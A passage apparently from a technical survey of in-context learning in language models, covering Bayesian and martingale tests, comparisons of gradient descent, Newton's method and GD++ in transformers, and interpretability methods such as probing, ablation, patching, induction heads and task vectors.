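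One result remained after the correction, which was that among smooth kernels, the answers were still more likely under shorter length scales. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards less predictable functions. The evidence would be stronger if they had also shown that the corrected test recovers the length scale of a known Gaussian process, but they report corrected scores only for language models.

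The same caution applies to two other results. With three or four inputs, the uncorrected scores favoured the smooth kernel. But examples are further apart in more dimensions, and the smooth kernel has the lower correlation at long distances, so it may have the greater variance in these cases. Fine-tuning on smooth functions also raised the scores under smooth kernels, but any improvement in accuracy would have done so.

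Researchers should therefore try a test of bias on learners whose bias is known before applying it to a language model. If the test can't identify those biases, its results on a language model mean very little. Researchers can give a smooth and a rough Gaussian process the same prompts, round their answers as the model does, and check that the test distinguishes them. It also helps to add random errors to the answers, because language models make mistakes that an ideal learner does not.

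### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Scoring answers under different kernels assumes that a language model behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner with some prior. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that in-context learning in general works this way. They assume each training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual format of a Wikipedia biography, which goes from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far.

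The same ability could explain in-context learning. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then continues with "Marie Curie was", the model can infer the concept that the examples share and predict "Polish". Formally, the prediction averages over all possible concepts, weighted by their probability given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

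A prompt of this kind is unlike the training documents, because a biography that has just stated a nationality does not normally move on to another person's name. Xie and colleagues model each document as a sequence generated by hidden states that follow one another at random, with probabilities set by the concept. They prove that, despite this mismatch, the most probable answer becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, if the right concept is among those in training and is distinct enough from the others.

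The proof also assumes the language model has learned the training distribution exactly. A model that has done so is Bayesian by definition, so the theorem shows that Bayesian inference would produce in-context learning. It doesn't show that real language models perform Bayesian inference. Transformers and LSTMs trained on artificial documents with hidden concepts did learn in context, which supports the Bayesian account for data with that structure.

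### The martingale test

Small transformers trained on linear functions come close to the Bayes predictor, but in that case the researcher chooses the distribution of tasks. Nobody knows what prior a language model would have. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, therefore tested a property that holds for a wide class of Bayesian learners, whatever their prior. This is the martingale property:

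p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ), for every k

After n observations, the learner must give the same probabilities for the next observation as for any later one.

Suppose a learner flips a coin of unknown bias and initially treats every bias as equally likely. After h heads in t flips, it predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(t + 2), which is 3/5 after two heads and one tail. If the learner then generates the next flip from its own prediction and adds it to the data, the prediction rises to 4/6 if the flip is heads (probability 3/5) and falls to 3/6 if it is tails (probability 2/5). The average prediction is still 3/5, as it should be, because a generated flip contains no new information about the coin.

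Suppose a learner gives heads a probability of 0.6, and its prediction rises to 0.8 after heads and falls to 0.5 after tails. This violates the martingale property, because if the learner generated the next flip itself, its average prediction would rise to 0.68 without any new evidence. Falck and colleagues describe a clinical trial in which a language model fills in the results of the patients not yet treated. If the model violates the martingale property, its forecast for a patient can depend on how many other patients' results it has generated first.

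They tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave the models a series of observations, let them generate more, and compared statistics of the generated data with those of a reference Bayesian learner. Given 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the expected range when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Deviations were more common when the models generated 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property in the main experiment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also violated it on descriptions of patients with and without a symptom.

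Another test measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about the coin shrank as they saw more flips. Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's uncertainty shrank more slowly than a Bayesian learner's would, while Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. The researchers conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

### What a violation rules out

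The martingale property follows from exchangeability, which means that the learner gives a set of observations the same probability in any order. By de Finetti's theorem, exchangeable learners are, under mild conditions, those that treat observations as independent draws given some unknown quantity, such as the bias of a coin, and learn about that quantity by Bayes' rule. A language model that violates the martingale property is therefore not exactly this kind of learner.

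Violating the martingale property doesn't rule out a Bayesian learner that expects order to matter. After a tail, a learner nearly certain that heads and tails alternate will predict heads for the next flip and tails for the one after, which violates the martingale property but not Bayes' rule. The theory of Xie and colleagues also allows for some dependence on order, because their documents are not exchangeable. Order usually matters in text, so it is reasonable for a model trained on text to allow for the possibility that it matters in a list of coin flips.

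This defence can easily make the Bayesian hypothesis untestable. Every language model assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens, and its next-token predictions are the conditional probabilities of that distribution. If any prior over sequences is allowed, then every language model counts as Bayesian. A testable version of the hypothesis has to restrict the prior, for example by requiring that the model treat the examples in a prompt as independent.

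Another reply is that language models are only approximately Bayesian. Falck and colleagues accept that no transformer will satisfy the property exactly, and note that small failures accumulate. If a model deviates from Bayesian prediction with probability 1% at each step, the chance of at least one deviation is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore mostly used short sequences, where violations are stronger evidence than in long ones.

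Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure how much the departures cost. They use the extra log loss that a model incurs compared with a Bayesian learner. On data that the Bayesian learner's own distribution generates, the expected extra loss equals the sum of the divergences between the two learners' predictions:

expected extra loss = Σ KL(bₜ ‖ qₜ)

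Here bₜ is the Bayesian prediction at step t, qₜ is the model's, and KL measures how far apart they are. A model can be sensitive to the order of observations and still have a small total divergence. The researchers mixed in 1% of a uniform guess before calculating the loss. After 256 binary observations, the extra loss per prediction was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. For comparison, predicting a fair coin has a loss of one bit per flip.

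After 256 observations, however, almost any sensible method predicts roughly the observed frequency. Chlon and colleagues therefore also compared the models with a rule that predicts exactly that frequency. After four observations, the models were closer to the Bayesian learner than to this rule, by about 0.13 to 0.15 bits. Much of that gap probably arises because the frequency rule treats anything it hasn't seen as impossible. These small-sample comparisons also average each model's predictions over different orders of the same observations, which hides the order effects that prompted the criticism.

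The linear regression results are more informative. A Bayesian learner's uncertainty varies across queries, unlike that of a simple least-squares prediction with a fixed error range. The models' predicted probabilities were closer to the Bayesian learner's in at least 85% of prompts. This is good evidence that their predictions are approximately Bayesian on simple numerical tasks, though it doesn't change the finding that they aren't exactly Bayesian.

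### Forgetting, overconfidence and drift

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, studied how language models depart from Bayesian updating. All the models they tested started out biased towards heads. As the models saw more flips, their predictions moved towards the observed frequencies, but recent flips counted for more than earlier ones. The researchers described this with starting counts α for heads and β for tails, and a discount γ. Each flip multiplies both counts by γ and then adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. The predicted probability of heads is α/(α + β), and γ = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating.

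The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version, and it ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across all eight models. The paper calls the discount slight, but it caps the total weight of all past flips at 1/(1 − γ), which is about 8 flips for Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 2 for the instruction-tuned version, and 11 for the model with the highest γ. Such a learner never becomes sure of the coin's bias, however many flips it sees. Discounting makes sense if the coin might change, and the coin in this test changed halfway through, from 75% heads to 25%.

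The discounted rule also shows why passing the martingale test proves little. If p is the current probability of heads, the average prediction after one more generated flip is

(γα + p)/(γ(α + β) + 1) = p

because α = p(α + β). The rule therefore satisfies the martingale property for every γ, although with γ below 1 its predictions depend on the order of the flips.

*BayesBench (2026)* gave models 100 flips of a coin with a fixed bias, one flip per turn. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones were frequently overconfident, predicting close to 0% or 100% even when the Bayesian prediction was far from both. Larger models responded more to the evidence but were not reliably more Bayesian.

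Researchers still find Bayesian models useful as approximations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, for instance, describes in-context learning in large models as inference over hidden concepts. Such a description can predict behaviour well even if it isn't exact, as the discounted rule does for coin flips.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, and fine-tuning reduced the drift. On one set of common-sense questions, however, the long sequences led to the correct answer only 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered once. Putting five independently generated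 answers in the prompt reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of Bayesian inference, and that a model can satisfy it and still be badly calibrated.

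## Can different mechanisms give the same predictions?

Different mechanisms can give the same predictions, in some cases on every possible prompt. A researcher who wants to identify a model's mechanism from its outputs must infer which function the model computes and then which steps it uses to compute it. More behavioural tests give better evidence about the function, but no number of them can settle which steps the model uses.

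### From test results to a function

Suppose a model agrees with least squares on 3,000 random prompts. A model that answers zero when the first entry of the query is above 50, and otherwise agrees with least squares, would give the same results. With standard normal inputs, none of the 3,000 prompts would contain such a query. The test can't exclude this function or any of the infinitely many others like it.

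Random prompts can still show that disagreements are rare. If the model disagreed on 0.1% of prompts, the chance of drawing 3,000 prompts without a disagreement would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A researcher who finds none in 3,000 can therefore be fairly confident that the model disagrees on less than 0.1% of prompts from the same distribution. That conclusion doesn't extend to other distributions, as the failures of Garg and colleagues' model on rescaled inputs showed.

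Two networks can also perform alike in one test and differently in a close variant of it. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) studied linear transformers, which have attention layers but no softmax and no MLPs. One version had unrestricted weight matrices, and the other had diagonal ones, which leave each head with only four numbers to learn. Both had to predict noisy linear functions, and the amount of noise varied between prompts. When the training noise covered a continuous range, the two versions had similar errors at every noise level. When training used only noise with a standard deviation of 1 or 3, the unrestricted version had lower error at those levels and higher error at levels it had not seen. The researchers believe that the two versions are not identical even where they perform alike, but say that more research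 is needed to confirm this.

### From a function to an algorithm

Even complete knowledge of the function a transformer computes would not show which algorithm it uses. For example, gradient descent and an iterative form of Newton's method can compute exactly the same function. As before, X contains the example inputs and y their outputs. The second-moment matrix S = XᵀX measures how much the inputs vary in each direction. Suppose for now that the outputs contain no noise, so y = Xw for the true weights w.

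Gradient descent starts from ŵ₀ = 0 and repeats the step

ŵₖ₊₁ = ŵₖ + aXᵀ(y − Xŵₖ)

where a is the step size (twice the α of the earlier formula). Because Xᵀy = Sw, each step multiplies the remaining error w − ŵₖ by I − aS. After k steps,

w − ŵₖ = (I − aS)ᵏ w

Newton's method builds up an approximation M to the inverse of S:

M₀ = aI, Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ

It then predicts with the weights ŵ = MₖXᵀy, which leaves the error (I − MₖS)w. Substituting the update gives

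I − Mₖ₊₁S = I − 2MₖS + MₖSMₖS = (I − MₖS)²

so every iteration squares the residual I − MₖS. The residual starts at I − aS and reaches (I − aS)^(2ᵏ) after k iterations. Three Newton iterations therefore leave exactly the same error as eight gradient steps, and ten leave the same error as 1,024.

For example, suppose the functions have one input, the only example is 1 → 2, the query is 1 and a = 0.5. The right answer is 2.

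| Gradient steps | Newton iterations | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.875 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.992 |

The match doesn't depend on the absence of noise. Eight gradient steps and three Newton iterations both produce the weights

ŵ = a[I + (I − aS) + … + (I − aS)⁷]Xᵀy

for any outputs y, whether or not S has an inverse. The two methods make the same prediction for every context and every query, so no behavioural test can separate them. On a real computer their rounding errors would differ, but by far less than the errors of trained transformers.

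The two methods take quite different steps. Gradient descent keeps a list of weights and compares its predictions with the outputs at every step, while Newton's method works on the inputs alone and uses the outputs only once, at the end. Someone who could see the prediction after each step would also notice the difference in speed. In the example, the predictions begin 1, 1.5, 1.75 for gradient descent and 1, 1.5, 1.875 for Newton's method.

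### What a construction proves

Many arguments that transformers perform gradient descent begin with a construction, a set of hand-chosen weights that would make a transformer carry out the algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues' construction uses several layers, including MLPs, for a single gradient step. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives a much simpler one that needs only one attention head without softmax.

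In this construction, each token holds an example's input and output together, as (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the last token is (x_query, 0). The head compares each example with the query by taking the dot product xᵢ·x_query. It multiplies the result by the output yᵢ and adds up these products over all N examples. After a change of sign, the prediction is

ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_query)

which is exactly what one gradient step of size η from zero weights would predict.

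"Gradient descent" is an accurate description of what the layer does, but the same formula has other accurate descriptions. Grouped as (η/N)(Σ yᵢxᵢ)·x_query, it is a rescaled version of the crude baseline in Garg and colleagues' experiments, which averages the products yᵢxᵢ. Written as (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_query), it is a sum of the example outputs weighted by their inputs' similarity to the query, with no weight vector or gradient. Von Oswald and colleagues note the link to kernel smoothing, a family of methods that average outputs in this way.

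A construction proves that some set of weights implements an algorithm, but training may not find those weights. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can run k iterations of Newton's method, using three layers to set up the calculation, one for each iteration and five to produce the prediction. A 12-layer network built this way could run four iterations. The 12-layer network they trained made final predictions closest to those of Newton's method after about 21 iterations, so it isn't following this construction.

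Von Oswald and colleagues checked whether training finds the weights they had constructed. They trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless functions of 10 inputs, with 10 examples per prompt. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size, even when the researchers scaled the inputs or the functions' true weights beyond the training range. They acknowledged that the underlying algorithms could still differ, so they also compared the layer's weights. After they corrected for a difference in scale that cancels out within the layer, the trained weights matched the constructed ones. A layer with the average of the two sets had the same loss as either.

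That is strong evidence that training finds the construction in this small network. Theory also predicts this, because other researchers have proved that a form of gradient step is the optimal solution for one-layer linear transformers, as Vladymyrov and colleagues report.

The evidence is weaker for deeper networks. These predicted better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, so von Oswald and colleagues compared them with a variant they call GD++, in which every layer also changes the inputs:

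x ← (I − γS)x

For a five-layer network, they tuned the step size and γ of GD++ for each layer, ten numbers in all, and its predictions matched the network's almost perfectly. Averaging the weights still worked for a network that applied the same layer twice, but it raised the loss for the five-layer network. A better correction might fix this. Without one, the case for GD++ in the five-layer network rests mainly on matching outputs, which they obtained by tuning those ten numbers.

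### Newton's method or gradient descent?

Fu and colleagues argue that transformers resemble Newton's method more than gradient descent. They used the same 12-layer design and training as Garg and colleagues. To see how the prediction changes from layer to layer, they froze the network and trained a new readout for each layer that turns its activations into a prediction. They then matched each layer to the number of Newton iterations, and the number of gradient steps, that gave the most similar errors.

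The number of Newton's method iterations that most closely matched each layer rose from 2 at layer 3 to 8 at layer 5, 14 at layer 7 and 20 at layer 9, or roughly three per layer. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

These two trends are one piece of evidence about speed. When both methods start from the same point, k Newton iterations equal 2ᵏ gradient steps, so any network that converges as fast as Newton's method must converge exponentially faster than gradient descent. The final predictions add little evidence. At the last layer, the similarity between the transformer's errors and each method's (1 would mean that they are proportional) was 0.994 for both Newton's method and the conjugate gradient method, and 0.987 for gradient descent. The researchers reject the conjugate gradient method because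 it converges more slowly than the transformer does from layer to layer.

The two methods are not exactly equivalent in these experiments, because Fu and colleagues start Newton's method from a multiple of S, M₀ = αS, rather than a multiple of the identity. The residual after k iterations is then (I − αS²)^(2ᵏ). This version makes slower progress in directions where the inputs vary little, so before it converges its predictions differ from those of ordinary gradient descent. However, if each gradient is multiplied by αS before it changes the weights, 2ᵏ steps of gradient descent give exactly the same predictions as k of these Newton iterations.

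The evidence is also partly internal. A purely behavioural test would have recorded only the last layer's prediction. The researchers got the earlier layers' predictions by fitting readouts to activations. A readout shows what information can be extracted from a layer, but the network itself may not use that information.

A further test used inputs with 100 times as much variance in half of the directions as in the rest, with new directions chosen for each prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge on this data, while Newton's method with 21 iterations still closely matched the transformer, as it had on ordinary data. A 12-layer transformer would need to perform well over a hundred gradient steps per layer to reach 2,000, so the result rules out a network that takes one ordinary gradient step per layer.

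Fu and colleagues' results do not rule out GD++. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that GD++ converges about as fast as Newton's method, and they offer this as a plausible explanation of those results. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S. The number of layers GD++ needs to reach an error of ε grows as log κ + log log(1/ε), whereas the number of ordinary gradient steps grows as κ log(1/ε).

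GD++ is faster than ordinary gradient descent because it evens out how much the inputs vary in different directions. If the inputs have a sum of squares s in some direction, a GD++ layer changes it to s(1 − γs)². For example, two directions might start with sums of 100 and 1, with γ set at every layer to 1/(3s), where s is the larger sum. The larger sum then falls to 4/9 of its value at each layer, while the smaller one hardly changes at first. Over eight layers, the ratio between them falls from 100 to about 45, 20, 9, 4.4, 2.3, 1.4, 1.07 and finally 1.003. Once the inputs vary almost equally in all directions, a single gradient step of the right size nearly solves the problem. Eight ordinary gradient steps with the best fixed step size would leave about 85% of the original error.

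GD++ thus uses gradient updates but converges at a second-order rate, like Newton's method. In a later version of their paper, Fu and colleagues cite the result as support for their claim. The remaining disagreement seems to be largely about what to call the algorithm.

### Do language models perform gradient descent?

Writers on language models use "gradient descent" in two senses. In the constructions, it updates a small linear model that exists only in the activations. In 2023, Damai Dai and colleagues made the stronger claim that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning the language model's own weights on the examples. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), Deutch, Magar and colleagues point out that evidence for gradient descent on a small model does not support this stronger claim.

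Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) raise a related objection in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They argue that proving a transformer can simulate gradient descent does not show that models trained on text do so. Their main evidence is that in-context learning is more sensitive than gradient descent to the order of the examples. The gradient over a set of examples is a sum, so order does not affect it. When they gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news stories in ten different orders, the output probabilities varied more than when they fine-tuned the model on the same examples. The same held when they fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two variants for which order can matter.

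The difference in outputs refutes the equivalence only for the versions of gradient descent tested. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent becomes sensitive to order if it processes the examples one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' experiments. The results for the two variants only partly address this, because the effect of order on those variants depends on the step size and the number of passes through the examples, so other settings might match the language model more closely.

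Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on accuracy and on the ten most probable next tokens. After fine-tuning on eight examples, LLaMA-7B labelled only 42% of news stories correctly. It needed 512 examples to reach 69%, which is comparable to its accuracy with a few examples in the prompt. The most probable tokens differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. In case gradient descent acts on only a small part of the network, the researchers also fine-tuned a single matrix in one layer. The gap remained, though they could not test every possible part. These results make the strong claim unlikely, but they leave open whether the activations contain a small model that the network improves by gradient steps. The researchers call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

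Shen and colleagues' argument from the number of zeros in the weights is less convincing. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero for a model of LLaMA's size, and the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But the layer would do the same calculation if the network stored its inputs in rotated coordinates, and the matrices would then contain few zeros, so comparing them entry by entry can miss a mechanism that is present. In Shen and colleagues' own data on GPT-J, an older language model, accuracy with examples in the prompt changed little over a stretch of training in which the weights changed steadily, so many different sets of weights can support the same ability.

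Deutch and colleagues re-examined the measurements behind the strong claim, which compare activations rather than outputs. Dai and colleagues had measured the similarity between two changes in attention outputs, one caused by examples in the prompt and the other by fine-tuning. Deutch and colleagues added a control, a model with random weights, which can't learn in context. On a set of film reviews, the similarity was 0.05 for the trained model and 0.09 for the untrained one. The untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one on four of the five datasets. On a second measure, based on attention weights, the trained model did better on three of the five, so the control undermines the first measure more than the second. Deutch and colleagues also showed that the way Dai and colleagues had normalised the activations could produce a similarity of 0.25 between two unrelated random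 changes.

The researchers also raise a structural objection. Fine-tuning changes each layer in response to the error at the end of the network, so the change depends on later layers. When a model reads a prompt, each layer depends only on earlier ones. The researchers devised a version of gradient descent with the same limit, in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns only from that. With this version, average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second. These values are still low, and the researchers could not exclude other causes of the rise, such as the version's larger updates. The objection is evidence against a match between fine-tuning and prompting in every layer, but the two could still give the same outputs.

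### Similar behaviour from different architectures

Networks with and without attention also behave similarly on tasks other than Boolean functions. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* compares seven language models using behavioural tests and interventions on their activations. Three are transformers, two are state-space models (Mamba and Mamba2), and two are hybrids with both kinds of layer.

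All seven models had similar learning curves on flipped labels, but they differed on tasks that depend on a text in the prompt, such as detecting hate speech. On those tasks, Mamba2 and the hybrid Zamba2 gained almost nothing from correctly labelled examples, while the other models clearly improved.

The interventions used function vectors, which are activations that carry a task's identity and make the model perform the task when inserted elsewhere. The researchers averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task, such as naming a country's capital. They then added the averages from the most influential heads to the model's activations on prompts without examples. On tasks that require recalling facts or words, this improved the performance of most models but had little effect on Mamba2. In the hybrids, most of the effect came from the attention layers. When the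 researchers instead replaced the heads' outputs with their averages over all tasks, Mamba2's performance fell about as much as the other models' did. They infer that Mamba2 uses these heads for something else, and speculate that it learns in context by a different mechanism.

The researchers also raise another possibility. Mamba2 divides its activations among many small heads, and each one may hold too little information about the task for the intervention to work. Mamba2 could then rely on the same kind of vector, spread across many heads. The models were also trained on different data. The comparison is good evidence that models with similar learning curves can respond differently to the same intervention, but only suggestive evidence that they use different kinds of mechanism.

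Outputs alone can sometimes reveal a difference between mechanisms. Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, which has no attention, on linear functions. Its errors were more similar to those of online gradient descent, which uses one example at a time, than to those of Newton's method (similarities of 0.954 and 0.920). The transformer's errors were more similar to those of Newton's method (0.991, against 0.806 for online gradient descent). The LSTM also fitted recent examples better than early ones, as one would expect from a network that has to compress everything it reads into a limited memory.

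### Do depth, simplicity and training narrow the candidates?

Someone who infers mechanisms from behaviour can reply that most algorithms compatible with a model's outputs are implausible, because a network has a fixed number of layers, training may favour simple solutions, and some weights are easier to reach through training. This is a reasonable reply, since scientists in every field use background knowledge to choose between theories that fit the data equally well. How much the argument helps depends on how much researchers know about these constraints.

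Depth is the most useful of the three because it rules out long sequences of small steps, such as 2,000 gradient steps in 12 layers. But many long sequences, such as eight gradient steps, have short equivalents, and depth doesn't distinguish Newton's method from GD++.

Limits on a network's size can also rule out fewer mechanisms than they seem to. Fu and colleagues found that transformers with only 32 or 64 numbers at each position could match least squares on functions of 20 inputs. This size doesn't rule out Newton's method, even though the method uses a 20-by-20 matrix M, whose 400 entries would not fit at one position. In the researchers' construction, the network never stores M. Each position holds only the vector Mxᵢ for its own input, which has 20 entries.

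Simplicity is harder to apply. Gradient descent and Newton's method each take about one line of code, so program length hardly distinguishes them. A short program is also not necessarily a simple solution for a transformer, as Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledged about their own measure.

Knowing what training finds has been most helpful for the single linear attention layer, where the trained weights matched a construction. Researchers learned this by inspecting the weights, and the knowledge doesn't transfer easily to other set-ups. In most experiments, for example, inputs and outputs are separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on such prompts, its loss matched one gradient step, not the two that a researcher would predict by assuming one step per layer. Just before the loss fell to that level, the first layer's output at each position became highly sensitive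 to the neighbouring token. The network had apparently used its first layer to join each input to its output, leaving only the second for a gradient step.

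## What do probes of a model's internals add, and where do they fail?

Two networks can make the same predictions by different steps, so researchers have to look inside a network to find out which steps it uses. They have three main methods. Decoding tests whether a model's activations contain a quantity, such as the least-squares weights. Ablation removes a component to test whether the model depends on it, and patching copies an activation from one run into another to test whether it is enough to change the answer. A claim about mechanism is much more plausible when all three agree, but each can give misleading results.

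### Decoding intermediate quantities

A transformer that runs a regression algorithm should contain that algorithm's intermediate results. Akyürek and colleagues looked for two of them in a transformer trained on linear functions of 4 inputs: the moment vector Xᵀy, which is the sum of each example input multiplied by its output, and the vector of least-squares weights.

The researchers froze the transformer and trained small probes to estimate Xᵀy and the least-squares weights from the activations of a single layer, with separate probes for each number of examples. Each probe takes a weighted average of the activations across positions in the prompt and feeds it into a linear map or a two-layer network. The probes could estimate Xᵀy from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12, but estimated both poorly from the input layer. With up to four examples, the probes relied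 mainly on the position of the latest output, the first at which the network has received all the examples.

For a control task, the researchers trained another transformer on prompts where every weight was 1. This transformer can add up the entries of the query, so it has nothing to learn from the examples. They then gave it prompts with random weights and trained probes on its activations. These probes had much larger errors than the original ones, so the original result doesn't just reflect what a probe can extract from any trained transformer.

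The control doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe does part of the regression itself. A transformer that can ignore the outputs in its prompt has no reason to keep them, so a network that gathered the examples in one position for some other purpose, such as finding nearest neighbours, might also beat the control. An example with 4 inputs is only five numbers, so one position could hold many examples for a two-layer probe to use.

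The two-layer probes did better than the linear ones, whereas in the researchers' constructions a linear probe would be enough, because each number has its own place in the activation vector and can be copied out. The trained network may store the same quantities in a nonlinear code, or it may store other quantities from which the probe computes them. This is a general problem with decoding, since a more powerful probe can recognise more kinds of code but can also compute more that the network has not. The readouts that Fu and colleagues fitted to each layer are less affected because they are linear.

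The order in which the quantities appear doesn't identify the algorithm either. Gradient descent from zero weights, Newton's method and the closed formula for least squares can all compute Xᵀy before the weights.

### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

A probe can find a quantity that the network computes but no later layer uses, or one that can merely be derived from other information in the activations. For example, suppose a network predicts by nearest neighbours and keeps all the examples in its activations. Once there are enough examples to determine the function, the least-squares weights can be calculated from those activations, so a good enough probe will find them even though the network never uses them.

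To test whether the network uses the weights a probe reads from its activations, a researcher has to change them. If the probe reads a weight of 2 and the query is 1, altering the activations until the probe reads 3 should move the prediction from 2 to 3. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) note in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* that predictions in ordinary transformers generally don't change in this way.

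Decoding is more convincing when researchers follow several quantities through the layers. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, trained 12-layer transformers on functions of the form

y = w·Φ(x) + noise

where Φ is a fixed neural network with random weights. It is the same in every prompt, and only w changes. The best method is to compute Φ(x) for each input and then run ridge regression on the results, and the transformers' errors came close to those of this method.

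Linear probes suggested that the transformers work in the same order. Φ(x) became easier to read from the input tokens over the lower layers, then harder again. It appeared later at the output tokens, where a regression procedure would need it. The ridge prediction became steadily easier to read across layers. In the clearest case, the transformer had computed Φ(x) by layer 5 and copied it to the output tokens at layer 6, and the regression seemed to start at layer 7. A linear probe can't compute Φ from the raw inputs, so the network must have computed at least the nonlinear part itself.

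### Cutting a network in two

Guo and colleagues then tested whether the upper layers could do regression without the lower ones. They cut a trained transformer at layer 4 and gave the upper part ordinary linear problems, with no Φ. The upper part had never received raw inputs, so the researchers put a small trainable layer in front of it to translate them. They call this a pasting experiment.

They tried three kinds of front layer. The simplest was a linear map that kept each input and its output in separate tokens. The second also copied each input into the token for its output. The upper part did reasonably well with both, slightly better with the copy. The third was a one-layer transformer, which let the upper part do almost as well as the best possible method. A newly trained one-layer transformer on its own had an error of about 1.01, no better than always guessing zero.

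That baseline is a little unfair, because a single layer can hardly pair the inputs with their outputs and also do the regression. The front layer may do the pairing, but the upper layers still have to fit the function, so the experiment is strong evidence that they contain a general procedure for linear regression. It doesn't identify the procedure, which could be gradient descent or a faster related method.

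### Ablation and patching step by step

To ablate an attention head, a researcher measures the model's accuracy on a set of prompts, then runs the same prompts again with the head's output replaced by something uninformative. Common replacements are zeros, the head's average output over many prompts, or its output on an unrelated prompt. The drop in accuracy estimates how much the model relied on the head. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads gives a baseline, because almost any damage lowers accuracy somewhat. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* points out that ablation measures how much a component matters but not how it works.

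Patching needs two related prompts:

1. Run the model on a normal prompt and save the activation of interest.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, for example one with the labels shuffled among the examples.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the same activation with the saved one and let the later layers continue.
4. Compute the share of the lost accuracy that returns: (patched − corrupted) / (normal − corrupted).

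If accuracy is 90% on normal prompts, 30% on corrupted ones and 75% on corrupted ones after patching, the patch restores 45 of the 60 lost percentage points, or 75% of the loss.

Ablation and patching can lead to different conclusions about the same head. If either of two heads can pass information about the task to later layers, removing one changes nothing, while patching either one restores the answer. Both results are correct, because either head is sufficient on its own and so neither is necessary.

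### Induction heads

The first component that researchers linked to in-context learning was the induction head. If "sat" followed "cat" earlier in a text, an induction head at the next "cat" attends to "sat" and makes it more likely as the next word. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one records at each position which token came before, so the position of "sat" stores the fact that it follows "cat". The induction head then attends to the position whose record matches the current token.

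Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. In small models without MLPs, these heads appeared during training at the same time as in-context learning improved, and removing them made in-context learning worse. But the researchers measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th token, and by this measure, removing most of the other heads appeared to increase it. They explain that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or from the context. If removing heads damages the general knowledge, the context helps more with those tokens, so the measured benefit rises even though the model has got worse.

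In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested two larger language models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing even a few induction heads lowered performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, bringing it close to guessing. On language tasks, removing these heads eliminated most of the benefit of examples in the prompt.

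However, literal copying can't explain all in-context learning. In the earlier translation prompt, "chien" occurs once and "dog" doesn't occur, so there is nothing to copy.

### Task vectors and function vectors

A model could instead compress the examples into a summary of the task and apply it to the query. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this by patching. A prompt might contain apple → red and lime → green, followed by a dummy query such as "plum →". They saved the activation at the last arrow after a certain number of layers. They then ran the model on "corn →" with no examples and replaced the activation at the arrow with the saved one. If the model answers "yellow", the saved activation, which they call a task vector, must carry the task. The dummy query ensures that the task vector doesn't already contain the answer for corn.

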